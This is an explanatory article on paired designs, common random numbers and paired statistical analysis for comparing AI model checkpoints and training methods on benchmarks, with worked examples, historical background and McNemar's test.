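# Paired designs and common random numbers for comparing AI model variants

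## Why two scores can differ by chance, and how pairing helps

Language model developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To choose between two checkpoints, they usually run both on a benchmark, which is a set of prompts (here, any test items, including tasks for an agent) with a rule for scoring the answers. Suppose checkpoint A solves 60% of 500 prompts and checkpoint B solves 63%. B may be the better model, but running the same test again might give 62% for A and 61% for B, and a new set of 500 prompts might give yet another gap.

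A paired design removes some of that chance variation from the comparison. Both variants get the same prompts and, where possible, the same random numbers, and the analyst studies the difference within each pair. The variants can be models, training methods, safety interventions or interpretability tools. Experimental scientists have used paired designs for more than a century, and simulation programmers have shared random numbers between runs since at least the 1950s.

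### How far scores move on their own

A model's score can vary when the same test is repeated with nothing changed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They used three models, two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. In each of the twelve combinations, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. In one scaffold, Qwen3-32B scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so someone who saw the lowest run first and the highest second could have reported a five-point improvement even though the model was the same.

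Even at temperature zero, which should in theory make the output repeatable, the same model in the same scaffold had scores ranging from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this to details of how the software runs, such as rounding in the arithmetic and the way a server batches requests. Two runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and the agent may then pursue a quite different solution.

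Other tests vary much less between runs. *Jais 3* (2026) reports running each benchmark three times on a family of Arabic-centred models, with almost 90% of results varying by less than a point. The noisiest benchmarks tended to be small. On one with 100 questions, scores typically differed from their average by about three points. In *DecoyCount* (2026), a test of how vision models count, the spread between repeats was thirteen times as large for the noisiest combination of model and condition as for the least noisy. So a noise figure from one model on one benchmark is a poor guide to the noise for another model or benchmark.

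Rerunning the same prompts measures output noise, the variation between one model's answers to one prompt, but not prompt noise, which comes from which prompts the benchmark happens to contain. Zhou and Wen (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both for 16 models on 99 programming problems. Unlimited reruns would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model, and by no more than 23% for any model. Most of the uncertainty came from having just 99 problems. So, at least on benchmarks like this one, it makes sense to start pairing by giving both variants the same prompts.

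### Some vocabulary

Variance measures how spread out a quantity's values are. It is the average squared distance of those values from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and has the same units as the original quantity.

A benchmark score estimates a variant's true score, the score it would get on all the prompts of that kind that could have been asked. The standard deviation of an estimate is called its standard error, and it measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true score because of sampling. For A's 60% on 500 prompts, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score gives a 95% confidence interval, here roughly 55.7% to 64.3%. The 95% means that if someone repeatedly drew fresh prompts and recomputed the interval, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true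 score.

B's interval runs from about 58.8% to 67.2%, so the two overlap heavily. This overlap isn't enough to call the checkpoints indistinguishable, because the intervals don't show whether A and B tend to score high or low together. Covariance measures this by averaging the product of A's deviation from its mean and B's deviation from its mean. It is positive if both tend to be high together and low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1.

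### The variance of a difference

The main result behind paired designs takes two lines of algebra. Write *a* for the distance of A's score from its mean and *b* for the distance of B's score from its mean. The difference A − B then sits at a distance *a* − *b* from its own mean, and

(*a* − *b*)² = *a*² + *b*² − 2*ab*.

Averaging every term over many imagined repetitions of the test gives

**Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).**

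(B − A has the same variance, since flipping the sign doesn't change any squared distance.) The first two terms depend on each variant separately, but the experimenter can control the last one, the covariance term, as Glasserman and Yao note in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers* (1992). If A and B run independently, on separately drawn prompts and with separate random numbers, the covariance is zero and the variances add, so the difference is noisier than either score.

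*DecoyCount* uses this independent case to decide when a gap between two single runs is worth discussing. Its threshold is 1.96 × σ × √2, where σ is the standard deviation between repeats and the √2 comes from adding two equal variances. With σ at 0.70 points, two runs have to differ by about 1.9 points to reach the threshold.

Suppose the two variances both equal σ² and the correlation is ρ. The covariance is then ρσ², so the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). Compared with independent runs, a correlation of 0.5 halves this variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it tenfold. If the correlation is zero, sharing the prompts leaves the variance unchanged. A negative correlation increases the variance, doubling it in the worst case, when ρ = −1.

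The table below shows the results for the two checkpoints above, whose variances are almost equal. The last column expresses the correlation more concretely, as the number of prompts that only one checkpoint solves.

| Correlation between A and B | Variance of the difference, relative to independent runs | Standard error of the 3-point gap | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Prompts that only one checkpoint solves (of 500) |
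|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 points | −4.4 to 10.4 | about 355 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.1 points | −3.0 to 9.0 | about 237 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.2 points | −1.3 to 7.3 | about 119 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 point | 1.1 to 4.9 | about 24 |

The scores are 60% and 63% in every row, but the interval excludes zero only in the last row. There, the checkpoints get the same result on nearly every prompt, and B does better on most of the few prompts where they differ.

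Positive correlation is reasonable to expect, because some questions are hard for nearly every model and others are easy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) argues that question scores are likely to correlate positively even across unrelated models, and calls the resulting cut in variance "free". In its worked example, two models' scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5. Each score has a variance of 1/12. The difference between the two models' scores has a variance of 1/6 if they answer separate questions and 1/12 if they answer the same ones.

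Negative correlation between the two models' scores would require a more unusual situation, such as each model being strong on the prompts where the other is weak. If both models have already run on the same prompts, treating the runs as independent doesn't remove the extra noise that negative correlation adds to the difference. The resulting interval would be too narrow because it ignores the negative covariance.

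### Fields, pots and queues

An early use of pairing appears in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, which the chemist William Gosset published in 1908 as "Student". He wrote that the value of a series of experiments usually depends on a mean, often the mean difference between two quantities. One of his examples used data from doctors who had measured the sleep of ten patients on two different drugs. Each patient was compared with themselves, so a naturally heavy sleeper could not make one drug look better than the other.

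Fisher's *The Design of Experiments* (first edition 1935) devotes a chapter to an experiment in which Charles Darwin tested whether maize plants from cross-fertilised seed grow taller than those from self-fertilised seed. As Fisher describes it, Darwin paired fifteen plants of one kind with fifteen of the other, matching each pair for germination time and growing both plants in the same pot. Poor soil in a pot would then hold back both plants.

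Fisher drew a lesson from this that carries over well to benchmarks. Experimenters had worried that adding more plots or animals would make their material less uniform, and so cancel the benefit of a larger sample. Fisher's reply was that only the members of a pair need to be alike. Different pairs can grow in different soils, and the comparison loses nothing. By the same reasoning a benchmark can mix algebra with contract law, provided both variants face every item. (The maize is better as an illustration than as evidence. *Fisher's randomization test and Darwin's data*, a later historical note, concludes from Darwin's own description that the plants were apparently not true pairs, though it finds no fault with Fisher's statistics.)

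The other root is computer simulation, where the experimenter controls even the random draws. In their 1953 paper *Methods of Reducing Sample Size in Monte Carlo Computations*, Herman Kahn and Andrew Marshall put "correlation of samples" first among three ways of getting more precision from a random simulation. A few years later, Kahn and Mann (1957) explained it in *Monte Carlo* with the example of a casino owner who wants to swap the roles of 3 and 4 in a dice game and know how this will change revenue. The owner could simulate many games under the old rules and many others under the new ones, but the small change in revenue would then be the difference between two large numbers that both fluctuate. It is better to score the same throws under both sets of rules. An opening throw of 7 or 11 then counts the same either way and drops out of the comparison.

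People who run simulations now call this the method of common random numbers. They give both systems the same random draws, so that chance affects them alike. This is easy to do because a computer's random numbers are pseudorandom. A program computes them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same sequence.

Queues are the classic example. Suppose a bank is choosing between one fast teller and two tellers who each work at half the speed. If each design gets its own simulated customers, one may look worse only because it had a busier day. If both get the same arrivals, a rush lengthens both queues at once. *Comparing Stochastic Systems Using Regenerative Simulation with Common Random Numbers* (Heidelberger and Iglehart, 1978) calculates the benefit of using the same random numbers for a similar pair of queues. The average number of customers in the system was 1.00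 with the fast server and 1.33 with the two slow ones, and the variance of the estimated difference fell to 8.8% of what independent simulations would give. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91. Across four such comparisons, the variance ranged from about 3% to 15% of its value under independent simulations.

The same paper also compared two rules for restocking a warehouse, a problem that the method was expected to suit particularly well. The variance fell by only about 4%, because the two rules reorder at different moments, so identical demand could push one stock level up while the other went down. Whether sharing random numbers produces a positive correlation depends on how the two systems respond to them.

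### Pairing in the design and pairing in the analysis

Pairing the design and pairing the analysis are separate decisions. In a paired design, both variants share a unit, such as a prompt or a random seed. A paired analysis takes the difference between the variants' scores within each unit and estimates the uncertainty from how much those differences vary.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes two ways to calculate the standard error of the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. The unpaired method combines the models' standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which leaves out the covariance term in the variance formula. The paired method computes the difference on each question, then divides the standard deviation of those differences by √N, where N is the number of questions. The covariance doesn't need to be estimated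 separately because the standard deviation of the differences already accounts for it.

If the variants share prompts but the analyst uses the unpaired formula, pairing still reduces the estimate's error, but the reported interval doesn't reflect the reduction. Fisher recognized that growing two plants in one pot removes differences between pots from the comparison, so those differences must also be removed from the estimate of error. Francis Galton, whom Darwin had asked to look over the measurements, instead sorted each group of plants by height and compared tallest with tallest, which discarded the information about which plants had grown together. Fisher thought this led Galton to greatly overrate how conclusive the experiment was.

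Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, analyses the same 44 runs of a simulated economy with and without pairing. A learning program sets tax policy, and each of 22 seeds supplies one run with a universal basic income and one without. In one set-up, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality. The paired interval for that change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. The unpaired interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves open whether inequality fell. For income per person, the unpaired interval was about ten times as wide as the paired one.

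These gaps are about what the variance formula predicts. The correlation between the two policies' wealth inequality across seeds was 0.963. With equal variances, that should make the paired interval about five times narrower than the unpaired one, and it was actually 4.6 times narrower.

Pairing scores is also a mistake when A and B answered different prompts. Subtracting the score of B's first answer from that of A's first answer gives a difference, but the two scores share no prompt difficulty for the subtraction to cancel.

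A paired analysis requires keeping each variant's score on each prompt. The covariance between the variants' scores can't be calculated from two leaderboard averages, even with their standard errors. Darwin hesitated over whether to print the height of every plant, but did so to show that his result didn't depend on a few unusually fine or poor ones. Fisher needed those heights to redo the analysis sixty years later.

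### Pairing and bias

Pairing changes the spread of the estimated difference but not its expected value, which does not depend on the covariance. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so Sharma's two analyses gave identical estimates and differed only in their intervals. Pairing does not bias the estimate even if the correlation turns out to be near zero.

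Pairing does not correct for a test that favours one variant. Suppose the scoring program accepts only answers in a certain format, and B saw that format in training but A did not. B will then score higher on many prompts for a reason unrelated to what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Adding prompts or sharing seeds only narrows the interval around this misleading difference.

Fisher worked through a version of this with the maize. If every cross-fertilised plant had stood on the west side of its pot and every self-fertilised plant on the east, and the west side got better light, the light would have added to the apparent advantage of cross-fertilisation. The estimate of error would not have revealed this, because it depends only on how much the difference within a pair varies from one pair to the next, and an advantage common to all the pairs doesn't change that variation. Fisher's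 remedy was to toss a coin for each pair to decide which plant went on which side. The same problem arises in model comparisons when, for instance, all of A's runs go to one server and all of B's to another, and random assignment deals with it in the same way. Random assignment can't remove the effect of the answer format, which favours B on any server.

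## Deciding which claim to test and which noise counts

"B is better than A" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own margin of error. Suppose again that checkpoint A solves 60% of 500 prompts and checkpoint B solves 63%. This could be evidence about those 500 prompts, about all prompts of the same kind, about the training method behind B, or about how well that method works across many tasks. The gap is three points for all four claims, but checking each one requires repeating a different part of the experiment.

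| Claim | What to repeat | Noise to count |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint B beats checkpoint A on these exact prompts | Answers to each prompt | Output noise |
| Checkpoint B beats checkpoint A on prompts of this kind | Prompts | Prompt noise and output noise |
| Training method B beats training method A | Training runs, as well as prompts | Training noise, prompt noise and output noise |
| Training method B beats training method A across tasks | Tasks, as well as training runs and prompts | Variation in the gap from task to task, and all the noise above |

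### These prompts, or prompts like these

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, use a statistical model to separate the variation between questions from the variation within them. NIST's summary of that work, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark and "generalized accuracy" as its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

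*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. A gets 50 right and B gets 52. Neither model's answers ever change between runs, so B is certainly better on those questions. But on a fresh 100 questions of the same kind, each model's total would typically move by about five, so the two-question lead is very weak evidence of which model is better in general.

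The narrow claim is sometimes the one that matters. Wang mentions driving tests with a published list of questions, and important open problems, where the goal is to solve that particular problem. But most people who run a benchmark want to measure an ability that extends beyond its questions, so they have to count prompt noise.

### Why 10,000 prompts can't replace a second training run

A claim about a training method covers models that nobody has trained yet. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order, so the same method produces a different model for each seed. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (*The MultiBERTs*, 2021) call the individual trained model an "artifact" and the recipe behind it a "procedure". They warn that a result for the artifact may not hold for the procedure.

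Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and a model's true score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a developer trains one model with each method, the two models' true scores will typically differ by about √(1² + 1²), or 1.4 points. Suppose also that, with 500 prompts, prompt noise and output noise give the measured gap a standard error of 2 points. Adding prompts reduces this standard error but doesn't reduce the 1.4-point difference due to seeds.

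| Number of prompts | Standard error from prompts and answers only | Standard error including training noise | How often equal methods look significantly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.45 points | 1.5 points | 55% |
| 100,000 | 0.14 points | 1.4 points | 85% |

The last column assumes that the tester ignores training noise and reports a difference whenever the 95% interval excludes zero. False reports should occur 5% of the time, but extra prompts make them more frequent by making the tester more certain that the two models differ. The models do differ, but only through luck in training. Five training runs per method, with 10,000 prompts, would reduce the full standard error to about 0.8 points. They would also let the tester estimate the training noise, which is impossible with one run per method.

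Averaging over many prompts mostly cancels the luck in individual answers, because the random choices behind an answer affect only that answer. It doesn't average out the luck of the training seed, which affects the whole model and can raise or lower the score on many prompts together. The same distinction appears in Wang's derivation of output noise, where the step in which the variance shrinks in proportion to the number of prompts is valid for answer seeds but not for training seeds.

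How much a training seed shifts scores on different prompts together has to be measured, and sometimes the effect is very small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined image classifiers trained repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. After long training, a network's errors on different test images were almost independent, and only five pairs of images departed from independence by more than 2%. When errors are this close to independent, a larger test set would also average away most of the training noise. After short training (up to 16 passes through the data), however, scores varied more than they would if errors were independent. These findings required repeated training, and the long-training data included 60,000 runs.

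Wang finds a similar mixture in language models by comparing models that differ only in their training seed. If the seed had no shared effect across prompts, about 5% of pairs should differ at the 5% level. More pairs than this differed on the nq benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. Wang therefore objects to using the spread between training seeds as the standard for whether two models differ. A bad seed can make training fail completely, and the resulting model really is worse. This objection holds for a claim about two checkpoints, but someone testing a claim about methods needs to take the failed run into account.

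Sellam and colleagues show how much the choice of claim can matter with the same data. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, and tested two ways to weaken its association between pronouns and occupations. The first method continued training the existing models on sentences with the gendered pronouns swapped. The second trained 25 new models on such sentences from the start. Bias, measured as a correlation across 60 occupations, averaged 0.256 with the first method and 0.192 with the second.

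They tested this gap with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the data at random, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result. The p-value here is the share of redraws in which the advantage disappears or reverses. Redrawing only the training seeds gave a p-value of 0.005, which is strong evidence about the two methods on those 60 occupations. Redrawing only the occupations gave 0.053, a result that applies to those particular models. Redrawing both gave 0.132, so even with 25 models per method, there was only weak evidence that training from the start reduces bias on occupations in general.

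A method's results depend on other sources of chance besides the seed. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) argue that strong evidence for one algorithm over another ideally requires multiple trials that also vary the data sample and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They found that varying more of these sources in an imperfect estimate brought it closer to the ideal one, while using 1/51 of the compute the ideal one needs.

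### Claims across tasks

One model may do better than another on mathematics but worse on law. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that model rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, vary substantially from one subject to another. To say which model is better across subjects, a tester needs enough subjects as well as enough questions.

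Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work this out for AI agents, using 22 benchmarks. They define the reliability of a ranking as *M* / (*M* + noise), where *M* is the variance of the differences between models that would persist under new conditions. If every model uses one scaffold, their formula for the noise reduces to

**noise = *S* + *B* / (number of benchmarks) + *P* / (total number of prompts).**

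Here *S* measures how much the models' relative standing depends on the scaffold, *B* how much it depends on the benchmark, and *P* how much it depends on the prompt, plus leftover chance variation. An unlimited supply of prompts removes only the *P* term. In their data, it would have raised the reliability of model rankings on any one benchmark by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Spreading a fixed number of prompts over nine benchmarks, instead of using them all on one, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

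Whether *S* counts as noise also depends on the claim. Someone choosing a model and scaffold together as a product wants to include the scaffold's contribution, and for such pairs Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994. For the model alone, reliabilities ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. The model-only figures are rough because each of the nine benchmarks behind them had only two or three scaffolds. The study ranked finished models, so a claim about training methods across tasks would also need repeated training runs.

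### Splitting the variance of a paired difference

For the claim about prompts of a given kind, the noise has two parts, and it helps to know which is larger. Write *x* for the prompt and *ε* for the random choices made while generating answers. E stands for an average and Var for a variance, with a subscript for whatever varies. The law of total variance, applied to the difference between the scores of A and B, gives

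**Var(A − B) = Var_x(E_ε[A − B]) + E_x(Var_ε[A − B]).**

The first term on the right is prompt noise. It takes the expected gap between A and B on each prompt, and measures how much that gap varies from prompt to prompt. The second term is output noise, the variance from answering the same prompt again, averaged over prompts. If A and B generate their answers independently, this is the sum of A's output variance and B's. (Coupled generation, where the two share random numbers, can make it smaller.)

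Suppose A succeeds with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.8 on half the prompts, while both succeed with probability 0.3 on the other half. The expected gap is 0.2 on one half and 0 on the other, so its variance is 0.01. A success with probability *q* has variance *q*(1 − *q*), so the output variance is 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40 on the first half and 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42 on the second, or 0.41 on average. Output noise therefore accounts for 0.41 of the total variance of 0.42.

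With *N* prompts and *K* answers from each variant per prompt, the standard error of the gap is

**√[(prompt variance + output variance / *K*) / *N*].**

In the example, 500 prompts with one answer each give a standard error of 2.9 points. Ten answers per prompt would reduce it to 1.0 point, and unlimited answers to 0.45 points. Adding prompts reduces both the prompt and output parts of the error, while adding answers per prompt reduces only the output part, so the best number of answers per prompt depends on the relative sizes of the two parts.

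Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between repeats of the same question and how much they vary between questions. In the NIST work, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with Formal Fallacies, the models were more consistent when repeating a table question, but their performance varied more from question to question.

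### Estimating the two parts

Wang's estimators need at least two answers per prompt from each variant. To estimate output noise, the analyst calculates the sample variance of A's scores and of B's scores on each prompt (dividing by *K* − 1), adds the two variances, and averages the sums over all prompts.

For prompt noise, the natural approach is to average each variant's answers on every prompt, take the difference, and calculate the variance of those differences across prompts. This comes out too large. The average of a few answers still contains some luck, which makes the gap appear to vary between prompts even when it doesn't. The correction is to subtract the luck that remains:

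**prompt variance ≈ variance of the averaged differences − (output variance / *K*).**

If two identical models each have a 50% chance of answering any prompt correctly, the true prompt variance of their difference is zero. With five answers per prompt, the uncorrected estimate would be around (0.25 + 0.25) / 5 = 0.1, and adding prompts wouldn't help, because every prompt has the same bias. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by treating 1,000 real answers per problem as the truth and drawing five at a time. Without the correction, the estimate of prompt noise had a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

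A more common way to estimate output noise is to run the whole benchmark several times and measure the spread of the final scores. This is valid but wastes data. In Wang's simulation with 100 prompts and five answers to each, the estimate from final scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual prompts. The prompt-level estimate is more precise because it uses the disagreements among answers on all 100 prompts instead of only five final scores.

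### What Wang found

Wang, a researcher at Meta, first released the study in December 2025 and has revised it since. The study applies these calculations to every pair of models on many benchmarks, over 100,000 pairs in all, using millions of scores on individual prompts. Some of the data, such as the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, has one answer per prompt and so gives only the total noise. The MATH500 data has about 1,000 answers per problem from each model.

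In paired comparisons, output noise was usually larger than prompt noise. On MATH500, the standard error from prompts was typically less than half the standard error from outputs. Zhou and Wen found that prompt noise was larger, but for single scores rather than paired differences. Pairing cancels the prompt difficulty that two models share, but it doesn't remove the random variation in each model's answers.

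*Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), the study's companion website, shows both effects in training curves on SWE-bench Verified. A single model's score had a total standard error of 2.2 points, and prompt noise alone would have given 1.8. The paired difference between two models had a total standard error of 1.9 points, but prompt noise alone would have given only 0.22. These models were closely related, which makes the difference between their scores vary unusually little from prompt to prompt.

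The total noise was also predictable. When two models of similar accuracy *p* each give one answer per prompt,

**Var(A − B) ≈ *p*(1 − *p*).**

For a typical pair of models, the difference between their scores on the same prompt has about the same variance as one model's score, so the standard error of the average difference is about the same as the standard error of either model's average score. This variance is half of what independent runs on separate prompts would give, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. The gap between the checkpoints at 60% and 63% would have to be about 4.3 points to reach the usual 5% significance threshold.

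Wang explains the rule with a simple model of difficulty. Two similar models have the same chance *u* of solving a given prompt, and *u* varies between prompts according to a Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so the models nearly always solve or nearly always fail many of the prompts. Its mean is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Each model's average output variance, the mean of *u*(1 − *u*), is then *p* − *p*² − *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)/2. Adding the variances of the two models gives *p*(1 − *p*). The difficulty model has no prompt noise, since the expected gap is zero on every prompt. It also implies that comparing a model with itself on two independent runs is about as noisy as comparing two different models.

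The rule has exceptions. On multiple-choice tests where the models do little better than guessing, Wang found noise closer to what independent scores would produce. The coding system SWE-Fixer produced outliers on SWE-bench Verified because some of its results came from applying a fixed filter instead of drawing a new answer.

HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. Wang gives these figures for typical models that solve about half of the problems:

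| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty, and averaging removes output noise. Each helps a little by itself, but only the combination deals with both. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired 95% intervals of around 7 points either side of a score. By that method, two models would have to differ by about 10 points to be told apart, and Wang notes that many of the comparisons show smaller differences.

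### What a training curve leaves out

Developers often compare two training runs by plotting benchmark scores as training proceeds. If one curve stays above the other, the difference looks reliable. Wang examines a case where runs A and B start from the same checkpoint and B scores higher on SWE-bench Verified throughout.

An unpaired bootstrap made the difference look meaningless, with A ahead on many of the redrawn sets of 500 prompts. The paired bootstrap gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Wang then averaged each prompt's scores over five consecutive checkpoints, and z rose to 3.5, a result that would occur by chance about once in 2,000 comparisons of equally good models. If all the noise had been independent output noise and the gap had stayed the same, averaging five scores would have multiplied z by √5, to 3.8. The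 actual 3.5 is close to that, which fits Wang's estimate that the prompt part of the standard error was only about a sixth of the output part.

So the curves gave the right impression in this case, but they may not always, because every point comes from the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to suit B, they will tend to suit B at every step, and the curves can be smooth and well separated even though another 500 prompts would put A ahead. Wiggles in a curve show output noise and the effects of continued training, but not prompt noise. The same limitation applies to *Signal and Noise*, which rates benchmarks partly by how much scores vary between training steps, though that rating is useful for developers who have to choose between training runs using small experiments.

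The z of 3.5 also applies only to these two training runs. To conclude that B's training method is better, the developer would have to repeat both runs with new seeds.

### Limits of the evidence

All of Wang's data comes from tests of correctness. The calculations would work for other scores, such as ratings of style or harmfulness, but the rule of thumb and the finding that output noise dominates might not apply to them.

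Wang's standard errors also treat prompts as independent draws. On SWE-bench, many issues come from the same software project, and a model that does well on one may do well on others. According to the companion website, correcting for such clusters might be necessary and would widen the intervals. The correction could matter most where the reported prompt noise is tiny, as with the 0.22 points above.

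Temperature also changes the balance between output noise and prompt noise. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, output noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and prompt noise was larger at 0.2, though the total was similar. Averaging many answers therefore helps less at low temperature. A tester who plans to use a model at 0.2 should measure the noise at that temperature.

Finally, averaging answers means comparing the models' expected accuracy, which may not be what the user cares about. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B has the higher expected accuracy, 50% to 10%. But if a program can check the answers, as with formal proofs, A can keep trying until it has solved every problem, while B will still solve only half.

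## Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose models A and B each give one answer to the same 500 prompts, and a program marks every answer right or wrong.

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 325 | 20 | 345 |
| A fails | 40 | 115 | 155 |
| Total | 365 | 135 | 500 |

A scores 69% and B scores 73%, a gap of 4 points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Evan Miller of Anthropic used much older statistics to explain how to put a margin of error on a gap like this between language models. Later papers have corrected or extended the method for small tests, prompts that come in a few large groups, and comparisons among many models.

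### From two result files to an interval

The tester first matches the two result files so that each row holds A's and B's scores on the same prompt. A prompt identifier is the best key. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) matched outputs by their input text where that was available and unique, and by row order otherwise. Matching by row order is risky because if one file lacks its third row, every later row pairs A's answer to one prompt with B's answer to another. The gap between the models' average scores hardly changes, so the mistake is easy to miss, but the correlation between the scores mostly disappears and the standard error of the gap grows to about its unpaired size.

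Missing and failed runs reduce the number of matched pairs. Each comparison in the steering paper was meant to use 500 prompts, but a few had only 498 or 499 matched pairs. Losing a couple of prompts at random does little harm, but losing prompts that are hard for one model can bias the result. Suppose B ran out of time on 20 of its 135 failures, and A solved 8 of those 20. The table above counts the time-outs as failures. Dropping them would leave 480 prompts, with 12 that only A solves and 40 that only B solves, and the gap would rise from 4 points to 5.8. If users would also face the time-outs, they should count as failures. If a server crashed, the tester should rerun the prompt or, if that isn't possible, remove it for both models and report how many were removed.

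The tester then subtracts A's score from B's on each prompt. The paired difference *d* is +1 on 40 prompts, −1 on 20 and 0 on 440, and its mean is 0.04. Miller's formula for the standard error is

**SE = √[ Σ(*d* − mean of *d*)² / (*N* − 1) / *N* ].**

Here the squared deviations add up to 59.2. Dividing by 499 gives a variance of 0.119. Dividing the variance by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.54 points. The 95% interval is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.54, or 1.0 to 7.0 points. The z-score is 2.6, with a p-value of 0.009.

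An unpaired analysis of the same answers would combine A's standard error of 2.07 points with B's of 1.99 to get a standard error of 2.87 for the difference. The z-score would be only 1.4, and the interval would run from −1.6 to 9.6 points.

The pairing helps this much because the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.71. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks, so the example is at the favourable end. With a correlation of 0.3, scores of 69% and 73% would give a paired z of 1.7. Miller recommends publishing the correlation along with the gap, its standard error and its interval. (The paper has one arithmetic slip: it prints the paired variance in its worked example as 1/9 instead of 1/12.)

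A row can also hold partial credit or the average score of several answers. The formula for *d* still works if the tester averages within each prompt before subtracting. Treating five answers to each of 500 prompts as 2,500 independent rows would make the interval too narrow. For multiple-choice prompts that the model answers without reasoning first, Miller suggests using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as its score, which removes output noise.

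Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. It changes the model under test, and it can turn variance between outputs on the same prompt into variance between prompts. In one of Miller's examples, a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between prompts triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

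### McNemar's test and the bootstrap

The 440 prompts on which A and B get the same result don't favour either model. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 60 discordant pairs. If the models are equally good, each discordant pair is as likely to go to A as to B, like a coin toss. The test measures how surprising a split of 40 to 20 would be:

**z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) = 2.58.**

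The p-value is 0.0098. This z is slightly below the earlier 2.60 because McNemar's test calculates the spread as if the true gap were zero.

The exact version replaces the normal curve with binomial probabilities. The chance of 20 or fewer heads in 60 tosses, doubled to allow for a difference in either direction, is 0.0135. The Python library in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) also offers a permutation test, which randomly flips the sign of each paired difference and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For right-or-wrong scores, this amounts to the same test, because ties between the models give differences of zero, which flipping the sign doesn't change.

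The exact version of the McNemar test is often too cautious. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often each version gives a significant result when no difference exists, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The ideal rate was 5%.

| Version of McNemar's test | p-value in the 500-prompt example | Average false positive rate | Highest false positive rate |
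|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0098 | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| With continuity correction | 0.0142 | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Exact | 0.0135 | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 0.0099 | 3.5% | 5.0% |

The continuity correction subtracts 1 from the difference between the two counts. The mid-p version takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the result that occurred, here exactly 20 heads. (The averages are lower than most real studies would see, because many of the scenarios had success rates close to 0 or 1.)

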